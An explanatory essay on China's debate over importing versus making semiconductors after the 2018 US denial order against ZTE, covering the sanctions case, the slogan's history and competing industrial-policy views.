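# "Buying beats making" or self-reliance: China's chip debate after the 2018 ban on ZTE

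## The 2018 ban on ZTE and the slogan "buying beats making"

Many of the phones, servers and network devices that China's factories sell contain imported chips, and Chinese officials, engineers and economists have long disagreed about whether this is a sensible division of labour or a strategic weakness. Those who favour imports argue that an established foreign supplier can usually offer a better chip for less money than a Chinese newcomer. Their opponents want self-reliance (自主可控, literally "autonomous and controllable"), meaning technology that China can design, make and maintain and that no foreign party can cut off. They call the view they reject "buying beats making" (造不如买), a slogan that often continues "and renting beats buying".

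The disagreement became a national argument in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department barred the company ZTE from buying American parts. ZTE was then China's second-largest manufacturer of telecom network equipment, according to *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* (Meyer, 2018). Within four weeks, ZTE had stopped its main operations.

### How the ban came about

The case began with US sanctions on Iran. ZTE won contracts to build and run telecom networks there and supplied them with American equipment, in breach of the US embargo. It also illegally shipped equipment to North Korea. The fullest account is the *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. In 2011, ZTE's legal department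 drafted a memorandum on evading US export controls, which the then chief executive approved. The resulting business with Iran was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In early 2016, with the US investigation well under way, ZTE set up a "Contract Data Induction Team" to destroy or sanitise records of its later Iranian sales. Each member signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan. ZTE later admitted 380 violations, 96 of them for obstructing the investigation.

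ZTE settled in March 2017 for $1.19 billion in combined civil and criminal penalties, of which BIS's share was $661 million. BIS suspended $300 million of its share and a seven-year denial order for a probation of seven years. The denial order would bar ZTE from receiving goods, software or technology subject to US export rules. Either penalty could take effect if ZTE broke the terms, which included answering BIS's questions truthfully.

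In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the US government that it had disciplined, or would discipline, 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. After BIS asked for pay and bonus records in February 2018, it emerged that ZTE had sent no letters of reprimand until about a month after the request, and that all but one of the people concerned had received their 2016 bonus. ZTE argued that it would not knowingly have risked a denial order, "which would effectively destroy the Company", to avoid some reprimands and bonus cuts. BIS replied that ZTE's motives were irrelevant, and that a further $300 million was unlikely to reform a company that had already paid $892 million. It activated the denial order on 15 April 2018, to run until 13 March 2025, and the Commerce Department announced it the next day.

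A small breach with a long record behind it triggered the ban. Secretary Wilbur Ross's explanation in U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) mentioned only that ZTE had made false statements and rewarded wrongdoers. But the order came during a trade dispute. AP (2018) noted that tension over technology was worsening and that the ZTE case predated it. Both facts are needed to understand why people in China could read the order as a punishment for lying or as a demonstration of power.

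President Trump strengthened the second reading. On 13 May he announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many jobs in China had been lost. US law enforcement and intelligence officials had advised against this, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). Ross announced a deal on 7 June. It put a compliance team chosen by the United States inside the company, according to PBS's *Commerce Secretary* (2018), and required ZTE to replace its whole board and senior leadership. Thompson Hine (2018) listed that replacement among the steps still outstanding in early July. ZTE paid, and BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, 88 days after announcing it.

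Press figures for the fine vary because they count different things. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) gives a civil penalty of $1.761 billion. That includes $1 billion in new money, $400 million that ZTE placed in escrow and would forfeit if it broke the terms again, and $361 million that it had already paid in 2017. The $1.4 billion figure in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018) leaves out the 2017 payment. In total, ZTE paid or deposited about $2.29 billion under both settlements, including the criminal and Treasury penalties. The new terms allowed ZTE to resume business but put it on ten years' probation, with a suspended ten-year denial order replacing the seven-year one.

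### How a denial order stops a manufacturer

The US Commerce Department could halt production at ZTE, even though ZTE assembled its own products, because its order bound both the company and everyone else. Under the order, ZTE may not order, buy, receive, use, sell, store or transport any item from the United States that is subject to the export rules, or negotiate about one. It also may not apply for an export licence or use an existing one, which would be the normal way round a control. No person, American or foreign, may export or re-export such an item to ZTE, so a distributor in Singapore with American chips in its warehouse cannot supply the company.

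The ban also did less obvious damage by restricting servicing. Nobody could install, maintain, repair, modify or test American items that ZTE owned. As the law firm Steptoe pointed out, the ban extended even to equipment with no American content if the person doing the work used an American item. A telecom network needs years of software updates and spare parts, so the effects reached well beyond Shenzhen. *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* describes consequences for network operators around the world and for owners of ZTE phones. Those phones ran Google's Android operating system, and many had processors from Qualcomm, an American chip designer.

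ZTE's exposure to the ban depended on whether any American part lacked a substitute that the company could fit without redesigning and retesting the product, and on how long its stock of that part would last. Even the stock was of doubtful use, because the BIS order forbade ZTE to use or sell what it had already bought. The American share of ZTE's components, for which the order gives no figure, would be a poor measure of exposure, because a base station that lacks one processor cannot ship, however many of its other parts are Chinese.

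ZTE's stock exchange filings record the stoppage. In late April it published first-quarter results with a profit of 1.69 billion yuan, and warned investors not to base any decision on them. ZTE's *2018 年第一季度报告正文* (2018) states that the results assume the ban had no effect, because the company could not yet work out what the effect was. On 9 May, ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) reported that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased." ZTE still had sufficient cash, according to the same notice, but the ban had stopped it from trading.

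By the end of July a new board had restated the first-quarter profit as a loss of 5.41 billion yuan, mostly because of the $1 billion fine. ZTE's *2018 年第一季度报告全文（更新后）* (2018) also shows that, excluding one-off items, a profit of 1.37 billion yuan in the first version became a loss of 28 million, partly because of larger inventory write-downs. ZTE forecast a loss of 7 to 9 billion yuan for the first half of the year. Since the first quarter already included the fine, the forecast implies a loss of roughly 1.6 to 3.6 billion in the second quarter, when operations actually stopped. That loss was heavy but survivable, and it reflects a ban that lasted three months instead of the seven years originally ordered.

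### What "making" a chip involves

Making a chip involves several businesses, so a company that wants to be free of such suppliers first has to decide which one to enter. A design firm such as Qualcomm designs the circuit with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from a few vendors based mainly in the United States. It then sends the design to a factory for a first production run, called the tape-out, which has a large fixed cost that is lost if the design has an error. The factory is usually a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC in Taiwan is the largest foundry, and SMIC is the largest in mainland China. Foundries depend on machines from a few equipment makers, mostly American, Japanese and Dutch, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Other firms package and test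 the chips. Even a working chip may find no buyers without an ecosystem, meaning the software, tools, developers and customers that make it usable in practice. A Chinese company that designs chips with American software and has them manufactured in Taiwan may say with some justification that it makes its own chips, but a denial order would still cut off its access to the software.

### Where the slogan comes from

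The slogan predates China's worries about chips and was first about ships. In 1974 the Fengqing (风庆), an ocean-going freighter designed and built in Chinese yards with Chinese equipment, completed a voyage of 32,000 nautical miles to the Mediterranean and back. Jiang Qing, Mao's wife and the leader of the party's radical faction, used the voyage to attack Premier Zhou Enlai. *The victorious return of the "Fengqing" long distance ship*, a note about a propaganda poster from that year, records the charge that Zhou followed "a slavish comprador philosophy" and preferred importing technology to developing it. In fact, Zhou had promoted Chinese shipbuilding and allowed purchases abroad when the country needed more ships than it could build. At a Politburo meeting that October, Jiang condemned any purchase of foreign ships as a capitalist line, and Deng Xiaoping quarrelled with her over it.

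The wording appears in print in March 1975, when 赵 (1975) attacked the line that "building ships is worse than buying ships, and buying is worse than renting" in *立奋发图强志气 走自力更生道路*, an article in the science journal 中国科学. He attributed the line to Liu Shaoqi and Lin Biao, two leaders who were both dead by then and disgraced by the party. The article is good evidence that the slogan was used as an accusation, but because he cited no speech or document by either man, it is poor evidence that they ever held the view.

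Parts of his case for making ships at home return in the argument over chips. Sceptics had said that a Chinese ship would not get past the Cape of Good Hope without an imported engine. 赵 replied that the engines of the Fengqing and its sister ship the Fengguang had each run for more than 2,200 hours, and that the Fengguang's cylinders had worn by an average of 0.15 millimetres per thousand hours, against an international norm of 0.20 for engines of the type. Workers at the Jiangnan shipyard had built the Fengqing's engine in a shed of reed matting, where they took precision measurements at eight or nine in the evening because the temperature was steadiest then. These details, if accurate, show that China could build a working ship, but not that building was better than buying. The slogan is a claim about cost, and 赵 gave no price for either ship or for a foreign one.

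The campaign against imports also did not follow the economics of importing. Whiting (1979), in *Chinese Domestic Politics and Foreign Policy in the 1970s*, compared press attacks on foreign technology with the contracts China signed. Major import contracts rose from $58 million in 1972 to $1.2 billion in 1973, then fell to $364 million by 1975. The press began its attacks in 1974, after the peak, and ignored the programme's real problem, which was that the oil shock had raised import prices and shrunk China's export markets. Whiting concluded that elite politics, particularly Zhou's failing health, drove the campaign.

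Popular histories of the slogan often include the Y-10 (运-10), a Chinese airliner that first flew on 26 September 1980 (Xinmin Weekly, 2022). Its link to the slogan is weaker than the Fengqing's, because practical problems are enough to explain why development largely stopped from 1982. Xinmin Weekly (2022) reports that China's civil aviation authority had doubts about safety and operating costs, and that the controls demanded unusual physical strength and fitness of the pilots. The harm came later, when some of the engineers and skilled workers who had built the aircraft left to make refrigerators, electric fans and minibuses.

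China then built American airliners under an arrangement with McDonnell Douglas, which fits neither half of the slogan. The Chinese-made share of the MD-90's airframe reached 70 percent, but the Chinese side did not own the design and could not develop a market for the aircraft on its own. Wu Xingshi, the first chief designer of the later ARJ21 regional jet, told Xinmin Weekly (2026) that this kind of localised production had taught China far less than the Y-10 did. Wu spent his career on the design side, so he is not a neutral witness. Still, the MD-90 suggests that local content can be a poor measure of independence, for chips as much as for aircraft.

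President Xi Jinping took up the slogan on 23 May 2014 at COMAC, the state aircraft maker, in front of the engineers developing the C919 airliner. According to the English report *Xi calls for large aircraft to boost power* (Zhao, 2014), he recalled that "someone" had once thought it best to rent aircraft, next best to buy them and worst to make them. "But we have reversed this notion," he said, and he promised more money for development. Like 赵 four decades earlier, Xi quoted no one who held the view. Nobody in these episodes defends the slogan in its own words. People defended narrower positions, such as buying the ships that Chinese yards could not yet supply, or declining an airliner that was costly to fly.

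The C919 was already late when Xi spoke. COMAC had planned its first flight for 2014 and had just moved it to 2015, but the plane did not fly until 2017, with engines from a French-American joint venture. Xi publicly rejected "buying beats making" for aircraft in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban, and the state began financing chip makers through a dedicated national fund the same year.

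## Was relying on foreign chips a mistake?

On 17 April 2018, the day after the US announcement, the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, published an editorial headed *发展国产芯片，中国不能三心二意了* ("China can no longer be half-hearted about developing its own chips"). The Global Times (2018) accepted the importers' main premise, that foreign chips had been cheaper and easier to obtain, but argued that cheap imports had bred inertia and that the country's dependence had hardened as companies kept choosing them. It said Chinese buyers had trusted their American suppliers and given little thought to a cut-off. The ban on ZTE had now proved the supply unreliable, it argued, and it expected Washington to use the same weapon more widely.

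China had long offered foreign companies access to its market in the hope of getting technology in return. The editorial argued that because the United States had rejected that exchange, China should use its market to support Chinese companies directly. China spent more than $200 billion a year on imported chips, and a sizeable part of that sum, it said, would make the growth of a domestic industry unstoppable. The paper did not want imports to end, but expected American chips to keep arriving on terms that China would control.

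The argument is strongest on risk. The price of an imported chip does not include the risk that a government will stop the next delivery, so a purchase that saves one company money can end up costing everyone who depends on that company. But the paper did not estimate how much extra Chinese chips would cost, who would pay the difference, or for how long. It also generalised from a company that had broken an embargo and misled investigators. The editorial reported that most analysts considered these offences a pretext, but admitted it could not tell whether the ban was meant to add pressure in the trade dispute.

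Nearly everyone in the debate cited the import bill. China imported $260.1 billion of integrated circuits in 2017, more than it spent on foreign oil, and exported $66.9 billion, according to customs figures in 王 and 李 (2018). The bill is a poor measure of weakness because many of the chips left the country again inside other products. CRI's *ZTE sanction affects global market, experts* (2018) put China's output that year at over 1.9 billion mobile phones and 300 million computers, or 75 and 95 percent of the world total. A better measure is how much China relied on imports for the chips that were hardest to replace. Zhu Jing of the Beijing Semiconductor Industry Association said in Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018) that imports supplied as much as 95 percent of high-end processors, reprogrammable chips and EDA software.

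### The seminar of 18 April

On the evening of 18 April, a young scientists' forum of the China Computer Federation held a hastily arranged seminar at the Institute of Computing Technology in Beijing. The institute, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had produced the Loongson (龙芯) processor 16 years earlier. 王 and 李, who covered the meeting for China Youth Daily, describe a table of Chinese companies' shares of the core chips in products such as servers, personal computers, network equipment and televisions. The share was zero in more than half of the categories, and the highest, for processors in mobile devices, was 22 percent.

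The organisers asked whether the table was accurate and, if so, whether Chinese engineers were less capable. The table doesn't show whether they were, because a share of zero may mean either that no Chinese chip exists or that one exists but nobody buys it.

Li Guojie, a computer scientist and the federation's honorary chairman, thought Chinese chips were behind and would stay behind for some time. He put the gap in manufacturing at two generations. He worried more that China was not yet improving fast enough to catch up within a few years. Every link in the production chain takes years of experience to build, and he warned that spending tens of billions of yuan in state money would not make the problem go away. He also asked the government not to disband a team or change direction just because it had no results after two or three years.

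Hu Weiwu, who led the Loongson project and ran the company that sells the processor, rejected "buying beats making" most strongly. He said that after the ban the only course might be to "abandon illusions". He compared Western chipmakers to people on the second floor and the Chinese to people still climbing, and said the Americans had just removed the ladder. He asked the government for a rope, meaning policies that would give Chinese chips more chances to go through new versions. Although he had a product to sell, Hu said wide commercial use could not be forced and might take another three to five years, even with tens of thousands of people already developing software for Loongson.

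The participants disagreed about how much China should build. Chen Jian, who ran a computing company, wanted policy to support the whole ecosystem, including software firms and the industries that use the chips. Even the Sunway processor, which had worked well in one of China's fastest supercomputers, lacked such an ecosystem. Han Yinhe, a researcher at the institute, replied that supporting every part would cost too much and might not work. He preferred a few breakthroughs in core technology (核心技术, the official term for technologies on which other industries depend), combined with specialities that rival countries would need. Under Han's plan, China would still import many of its chips, but it could withhold its specialities if rivals cut off its supply.

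### Why nobody used Chinese chips

Many speakers at the seminar thought that China could already design a working processor. The trouble, they said, was that nobody used it.

A new processor has faults that its designers discover only when customers run it in machines and on tasks the designers did not foresee. Sales also fund the next tape-out, and having more customers gives programmers more reason to adapt software to the chip. But the first customer bears the risk of failure, while most of the benefit goes to later customers and the chip's maker. A server manufacturer therefore does best to wait until somebody else has tried the chip. If every manufacturer waits, the chip does not improve, and its poor record seems to justify waiting. Meanwhile, the established foreign chip keeps improving as people use it, so the gap can widen even if the Chinese engineers do good work.

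A young chip company can run out of money at this stage. Sheng Wenjun, founder of the Shanghai firm Telink, told Wang and Li that one tape-out cost several million yuan. Around 2010 his team began designing chips for internet-connected devices, planning to sell the chips from about 2012, but when they were ready, most of the devices were still concepts. Telink survived by modifying the chips slightly for consumer electronics, which brought in most of its revenue until 2014. Sheng saw other chip firms close or shrink in those years.

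One Chinese supplier did find a first customer, in the satellite industry. Zhao Yuanfu, who develops radiation-resistant chips at the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, recalled in Sixth Tone's *A State Scientist's Views on China's Microchip Industry* that in the early 2000s "no one would use them". When another branch of the corporation came to negotiate a price for one circuit in 2003, Zhao told it to pay whatever it liked, as long as the circuit flew. The circuit worked, and two years later his team received an order for backup circuits for an early satellite of BeiDou, China's navigation system. When a core chip malfunctioned during a launch in 2008, the backups took over. Zhao thinks this was when domestic customers accepted that the chips could compete. A BeiDou satellite now carries more than 1,000 of them.

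The conditions were unusually favourable. Seller and buyer belonged to the same state group, and the United States had restricted exports of space-grade chips to China for decades, so the buyer had less choice than a maker of personal computers. Zhao said space-grade chips tend to be simpler to design and manufacture than civilian ones. His account shows that a patient first customer can break the deadlock, but a satellite programme, unlike the personal computer market, does not need millions of programmers to rewrite their software.

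Li Guojie wanted the state to provide such customers on a much larger scale. In *"中兴事件"给科技工作的启示*, an essay published that summer, Li (2018) argued that trial and error in use, and the ecosystem it produces, mattered as much as mastering core technology. More than anything else, including further research grants, he thought Chinese chip and software makers needed the chance to have their products tried and improved. Winner-take-all markets rarely offer that chance, so he wanted government departments and state-owned enterprises to act as a "base area" for domestic suppliers. Building the ecosystem, he wrote, might cost more than a trillion yuan. Li asserted that two centuries of industrial history showed that no latecomer could reach the high end through the market alone, though he gave no examples.

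He thought replacing every import was neither possible nor necessary. The first task, in his view, was to sort imports by urgency and identify the chips that were real chokepoints (卡脖子, inputs that a foreign supplier can withhold and that China cannot quickly replace). This aim was narrower than that of the Global Times. It would leave most imports alone and accept higher costs only where a cut-off would do serious harm.

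Wei Shaojun, who directed Tsinghua University's Institute of Microelectronics, doubted that a protected market was enough to develop high-end chips. In *发展高端芯片不能自娱自乐*, a speech from late 2018 whose title warns against developing high-end chips for one's own amusement, Wei (2018) agreed that such a market gave Chinese chips room for trial and error. But he put its size at less than 5 percent of the whole market. Domestic processors could earn about 40 million yuan a year there, which would not pay for a single tape-out of a new one. A company that stayed there would also not face the competition in the other 95 percent. Li's proposal therefore depends on how much state buyers order. Their orders can supply the early experience, but if they stay as small as Wei estimated, they cannot finance later generations of chips.

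### Would an earlier decision have helped?

Ni Guangnan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, thought China should have decided to develop its own chips sooner. He told the Global Times on 30 April that China had decided to build the BeiDou navigation system more than a decade earlier, and that it was now very useful. If China had made the same decision about chips, he said, it might already have its own and would not be vulnerable to sanctions. According to Chinascope's English version of the interview, *Chinese Academician of Engineering Ni Guangnan Discusses the Lesson China Has Learned*, he added that a newcomer could not break an established monopoly by market rules alone. He acknowledged that many countries managed without these technologies, and said China needed them only if it wanted to be an internet power.

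Taken literally, his counterfactual is wrong, because China had made such a decision. Sixth Tone dates heavy state investment to the 1980s and mentions the 909 Project of 1996, a 4-billion-yuan plan to mass-produce good chips. The government had offered the industry policy support since at least 2000, and the Loongson project began in 2001. By 2018 Loongson's customers were mainly in defence, according to Caixin Global.

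A more defensible version of Ni's claim is that China had decided but had not spent enough. Loongson's early budget supports this. Tang Zhimin, its chief scientist from 2000 to 2006, recalled in 网易's *唐志敏：走过龙芯、海光及象帝先后，要让 RISC-V 一统天下* (2026) that a state research programme invited proposals for processors in 1998 or 1999, at 200,000 yuan each, and rejected his. Li Guojie, indignant, found 7 million yuan in the institute's own funds. In 2001 the state programme agreed to provide 5 million, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences then added more than 30 million. The total, a little over 42 million yuan, was about one percent of the 909 Project's funding. The team was a few teachers and about a dozen students. They adopted an existing American instruction set, the commands through which software controls a processor, because designing their own would have been too much work.

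More money would probably have produced a better processor sooner. It is less clear whether anyone would have bought it, given the complaints at the seminar. Chinese industry could not always use the advanced skills available to it. Xie Zhifeng, who later co-founded SMIC, told 顾 (2026), in *一个参与创办中芯国际的人，重新审视中国AI造芯热*, that he had looked for work in Shanghai in 1993 after years abroad. The general manager of Shanghai Belling, a local chip company, told him his technology was too advanced for the firm and he should spend a few more years in America. BeiDou is a weak comparison because the state commissioned the satellites and did not have to persuade thousands of companies to choose them over a better-known product.

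A good Loongson processor would not have saved ZTE either. Caixin Global's *China Should Slash Reliance on Foreign Chips*, an opinion piece from 18 April, reported that ZTE bought as much as 40 percent of its chips and other components from American partners. These included memory from Micron, phone chips from Qualcomm and optical parts from two smaller firms, Oclaro and Acacia. A home-grown processor would have replaced none of them. The writer thought a similar ban would hurt Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, much less, because Huawei's better phones used chips from its own subsidiary, HiSilicon. Huawei's case is the best evidence for Ni's view, because the company could act as HiSilicon's first customer and so avoid the deadlock over use. But Huawei was independent only in chip design, since TSMC manufactured HiSilicon's most advanced chips.

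Tang had meanwhile concluded that making everything at home was the wrong test. He later led development at Hygon, a Chinese company that based its processors on technology from the American firm AMD. Critics on internet forums called him a "foreign comprador", much the same insult that Jiang Qing's camp had used in 1974. Tang told NetEase that self-reliance and security were different things, because a home-made product with few users has had little testing and may have more security holes. He preferred to take over a mature design, remove whatever was unsafe and learn to change the rest. Tang was defending his own deal, but his point about testing follows from the loop Li and Hu described.

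### ZTE's fault, or the price of specialisation

Some commentators blamed the company more than the country's dependence. The harshest text, dated 20 April, circulated as a report from the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees China's large state enterprises. Its author called ZTE's dealings with the US authorities "stupid and passive" and complained that the company's legal team existed in name only. A secretary to the chairman had carried a computer holding documents about Iranian sales into the United States, where customs officers seized it. The author added that other Chinese companies were now suffering for ZTE's dishonesty.

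It is unclear how far the report represented SASAC's views. According to Quartz's *An internal Chinese government report slammed telecom giant ZTE for lying*, the news portal Sina wrote about it on 22 April, and the article soon disappeared. A staff member at SASAC's research centre confirmed that the named author, Wang Jiang, was affiliated with the centre, but could not say whether the report was authentic. The report went against the public mood. The editor of the Global Times had declared on social media that "[We] are all ZTE people", and a photograph of a restaurant offering free meals to ZTE's employees spread online.

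Almost nobody concluded from ZTE's misconduct that a company could safely go on buying American chips if it obeyed US law. In Cody and Luo's summary, the SASAC text itself advised China to develop core technology and said that experience had shown the country could not simply buy it. A Sina commentary of 19 April, described in Chinascope's *We can Never Win if we are just working*, blamed ZTE but still called for patient investment in technology. The official news agency Xinhua took a similar line in May. CCAS's *China-Economy* quotes it as admitting that ZTE had done wrong, but asking whether the offence deserved "the death penalty". Blaming ZTE was consistent with calling for domestic technology, since the company's misconduct led to the ban but its dependence on American chips was why production stopped.

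The People's Daily suspected that the ban had a larger purpose. Its comment of 19 April, which Sinocism's *2nd anniversary of Xi's big cyber speech* reproduces, noted that a seven-year ban would last until 2025, the target year of China's industrial plan Made in China 2025. This is weak evidence, because the seven-year term was set in ZTE's 2017 settlement, a year before the trade dispute escalated.

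Wang Changlin, a deputy head of the state planning commission's research academy, told reporters that the ban on ZTE would have some effect on China's high-tech industry but was less serious than some commentators claimed. He described an electronics industry in which the United States did the core research and made the most advanced products, Japan and South Korea came next, and China did the assembly. These countries depended on one another, he argued, and China's part was necessary. Its position had also given it a full range of suppliers and a huge home market, which it could now use to build its own core technology.

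Wang was right that a cut-off hurts both sides. ZTE was the biggest customer of both Oclaro and Acacia, and the shares of its worst-hit American supplier fell by more than 30 percent, according to the Global Times. But the damage was unequal, because American suppliers lost sales while ZTE lost the ability to make its products. Mutual dependence protects the weaker party only if it can hold out long enough for the other side's losses to matter. Wang's case is more persuasive about the preceding decades, because assembly with imported chips had helped China build the industry that the ban threatened. He did not think the arrangement should last, and told CRI that China was fully capable of building its own "relatively advanced and complete" chip industry.

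### The official answer

President Xi Jinping spoke on 20 April at a national conference on cybersecurity and information technology, attended by all seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center*, he called core technologies "important instruments of the state" and connected them with China's goal of becoming a "cyber superpower". Official media published only a summary of the speech. Besides state investment, Xi called for fair markets and stronger protection of intellectual property, and he opposed monopolies.

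Two days later a summit on "Digital China" opened in Fuzhou with a letter from Xi. Jack Ma, chairman of Alibaba, told the audience that core technology was difficult but within reach, and that a great company should be judged by its mastery of core technology and the responsibility it took on, not by its market value or share. Pony Ma, who ran Tencent, said that a digital China needed breakthroughs in core technology. Li Guojie later used their companies, both world-class in online services, to illustrate what he called a top-heavy industry, strong in services and weak in the hardware and basic software underneath. He had counted 14 American chip firms and no Chinese ones in a 2016 list of the world's 2,000 largest companies.

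Xi then visited semiconductor and fibre-optic companies in Wuhan, where he called for self-reliance and praised what China had achieved under Cold War isolation. On 28 May he told the country's two leading scientific academies that key core technologies could not be asked for, bought or begged for.

Little of this was new. Xi had told scientists in March 2013 that "Money can't buy us core technology", according to a collection of his remarks in Sinocism. In April 2016 he compared a company that relied on foreign core components to a house built on someone else's foundations. In the same speech he discussed the dispute between those who wanted to start afresh without foreign technology and those who wanted to stand "on the shoulders of giants". He found both positions a little too absolute, and said China had to develop the most critical technologies itself but should not close its doors.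 The People's Daily also argued against closure during the ZTE affair, warning that it would lead to a "blind alley", in an editorial quoted in China-US Focus' *How the ZTE Case Will Affect U.S.-China Relations* (2018).

The formula did not specify which chips counted as critical or how much more China should pay for its own, and the economist Wu Jinglian was among those who feared an open-ended commitment. The ban changed buyers more than doctrine. Wei observed that by the end of 2018, equipment makers that had shut out Chinese chips were beginning to take them seriously.

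## How far should the state go to replace imports?

Wu Jinglian, one of China's best-known economists, raised fears about a state-led chip programme five years before the ban. He did so in a 2013 letter to Miao Wei, the minister of industry and information technology, about an official report on how the chip industry could catch up. The business magazine Caixin published the letter in English in April 2018, while ZTE was in the headlines, as *Government-Led Chip Technology Drive Could Lead to Low Efficiency, Corruption*. Because Wu was making a forecast and not commenting on the ban, readers can compare his warning with what happened later.

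### Wu Jinglian's letter

Wu agreed with the report that the industry lacked money and experienced technical teams. He was less happy with the remedy, a 200 billion yuan fund that would combine money from the central government, local governments and private companies. A specialist management firm would invest it in leading chip companies.

Wu thought any such investment had to preserve hard constraints on company budgets, so that a company losing money would have to cut its costs or close. Managers of a company that officials have chosen and financed can reasonably expect more help, because its failure would embarrass those officials. Wu had seen local leaders choose which companies in other new industries received investment. He wrote that the money had an immediate effect but gave companies no reason to become more efficient. It often led to corruption and waste, made the recipients dependent,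 and discouraged companies that had received nothing.

Wu wanted the state to pay for basic research and for technology that a whole industry could use, since small companies could not afford long projects with uncertain results. He thought scientists, not bureaucrats, should judge that research. Companies should develop the products and recruit the talent, and they could set up joint laboratories to work on technical problems they shared. He cited Taiwan's industrial technology institute, founded in 1973, and a Japanese chip research consortium of five large companies that received 40 percent of its money from the government. If the state insisted on investing in companies as well, an independent organisation should choose the investments. Wu suggested modelling it on private venture funds, whose managers bear unlimited liability for their decisions.

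His examples involved a lot of public money, so he was arguing about how the state should spend and who should bear the losses. Other Chinese economists disagreed about whether the state should steer industries at all. *Debating China's Industrial Policy + Jordan in London* (Welch, 2024) describes a 2016 debate at Peking University in which Justin Lin compared the first company to try a new technology to the first person to eat a crab. If the crab is poisonous, only that person suffers, and if it is good, everyone else gets to eat crab too. Lin concluded that the state should share the risk. Zhang Weiying replied that nobody had needed a subsidy to eat the first crab, that officials could not predict which technologies would succeed, and that companies would bribe them for support.

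Lin's crab illustrates the problem of finding the first customer for a Chinese processor. But as Welch points out, neither Lin nor Zhang discussed national security, which after April 2018 was the main reason for wanting Chinese chips. A programme can be inefficient by Zhang's standard and still be worth its cost as insurance against a cut-off. According to China Policy's *China should pursue accomodating industrial policy*, Bai Chong'en, an economist at Tsinghua University, told a competition policy forum in July 2018 that studies of Chinese and Japanese industrial policies had not found the intended gains in productivity. The security argument makes this evidence weaker, because such studies measure output per unit of input in normal times and leave out the value of being able to keep producing under a ban.

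Even if the state replaces imports as a form of insurance, someone needs to answer for the programme's cost. At a closed seminar in February 2019, according to a summary by the China Development Research Foundation, the foundation's deputy secretary-general, Fang Jin, said that much of China's industrial policy was opaque and separated power from responsibility, which made it hard to hold anyone accountable for failures or to reward those behind the successes.

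### How many processors pay for a tape-out?

Wei Shaojun put protected processor sales at about 40 million yuan a year, which is too little for one tape-out. A rough calculation shows how large a guaranteed market would have to be. Suppose a processor sells for 1,000 yuan and half of that goes on manufacturing, packaging and testing (both numbers are illustrative, since Wei gave neither). Sales of 40 million yuan then mean 40,000 processors and leave 20 million yuan, so even a 40-million-yuan tape-out would take two years of sales, with nothing left for salaries. If the company also employs 200 engineers at 500,000 yuan a year each and does one tape-out a year, its fixed costs are 140 million yuan. To break even, it would have to sell 280,000 processors a year, seven times as many as the protected market would take. An error that forced a second tape-out would add another 80,000.

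It is unclear whether Wei's figure of 40 million yuan meant the sales of one Chinese processor company or of all of them. He put the upper limit for the protected share at 5 percent of China's processor market. If 40 million yuan were 5 percent, the entire market would be worth 800 million yuan, or less than 3 yuan for each of the 300 million computers that Chinese factories assembled in a year. Either he was describing a single company, or protected buyers were ordering far less than 5 percent. In the second case, each additional Chinese processor company would leave fewer sales for the others.

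China had many chip design firms to share the orders. Wei counted 1,380, of which 88.6 percent had fewer than 100 employees and more than 600 had annual revenue below 10 million yuan. Each of these 600 would need more than four years' revenue to pay for a single processor tape-out. Together they could have earned at most about 3 percent of the design industry's 2017 sales of 207 billion yuan.

Wei blamed this partly on a lack of ambition. The design industry had grown by 43.8 percent a year since 1999, first with smart cards, then communications chips, then chips for mobile devices, while largely avoiding processors and memory. Avoiding them was sensible for a small firm, though, because a simple chip like Telink's cost only several million yuan to tape out. Wei wanted engineers in small firms to move to the industry's leaders but did not explain how. Wu's objection applies if officials choose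 the leaders, and local governments have to let their own firms close if the leaders are to emerge through competition.

Wei also said that after the ban almost everyone in the industry was announcing shortcomings, because the government seemed ready to put resources into any that somebody named. He thought China had one real shortcoming, its lack of good high-end chips, and that it should put more effort into areas where it could get ahead. His example was a "software-defined chip" that his own team had spent more than a decade developing, so he had a stake in where the resources went.

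### The replies to Wu

Despite his criticism, Wei did not want the state to withdraw. He told Caixin Global that the government had once believed the market could develop the chip industry, "but that is actually not feasible". In the same article, Zhang Suyang, a partner at a technology investment fund, explained that few private investors will choose chips as long as almost anything else offers higher profits. Ye Tianchun of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microelectronics had seen this in practice. In May 2018 he told China Electronics News (2018) that central and local governments had put in their money, though local governments had put in somewhat less than promised, while most private money was still going into fashionable concepts. He had some sympathy for fund managers, who had to consider how long a chip company takes to repay an investment.

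Wei's account of the past is open to dispute. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) describes a government that was already promoting import substitution before 2014 and responded to disappointing results by doing more of it. In the 1990s the state put billions of yuan into chip factories that were out of date when they opened, according to the South China Morning Post's 2018 column *China reliant on US core technology for some time*. These are failures of state direction at least as much as of the market. According to *Silicon Triangle*, the one company that broke through commercially before 2014 was HiSilicon, whose first customer was its parent, Huawei. Its success fits Wu's advice better than Wei's, although few Chinese companies were large enough to do the same.

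The Tsinghua economist Ju Jiandong proposed a much bigger guaranteed market in May 2022, calling for Chinese technology to have at least 30 percent of the Chinese market. In the lecture, which CSIS translated as *Industrial Structure Upgrading Requires Forming an "Innovation-Scale" Virtuous Cycle*, he argued that without sales there were no profits to pay for research, and that American chips had taken the sales. In a July 2018 paper, Ju had treated the trade dispute as a shock from which China could recover in five to ten years through active policy and structural change.

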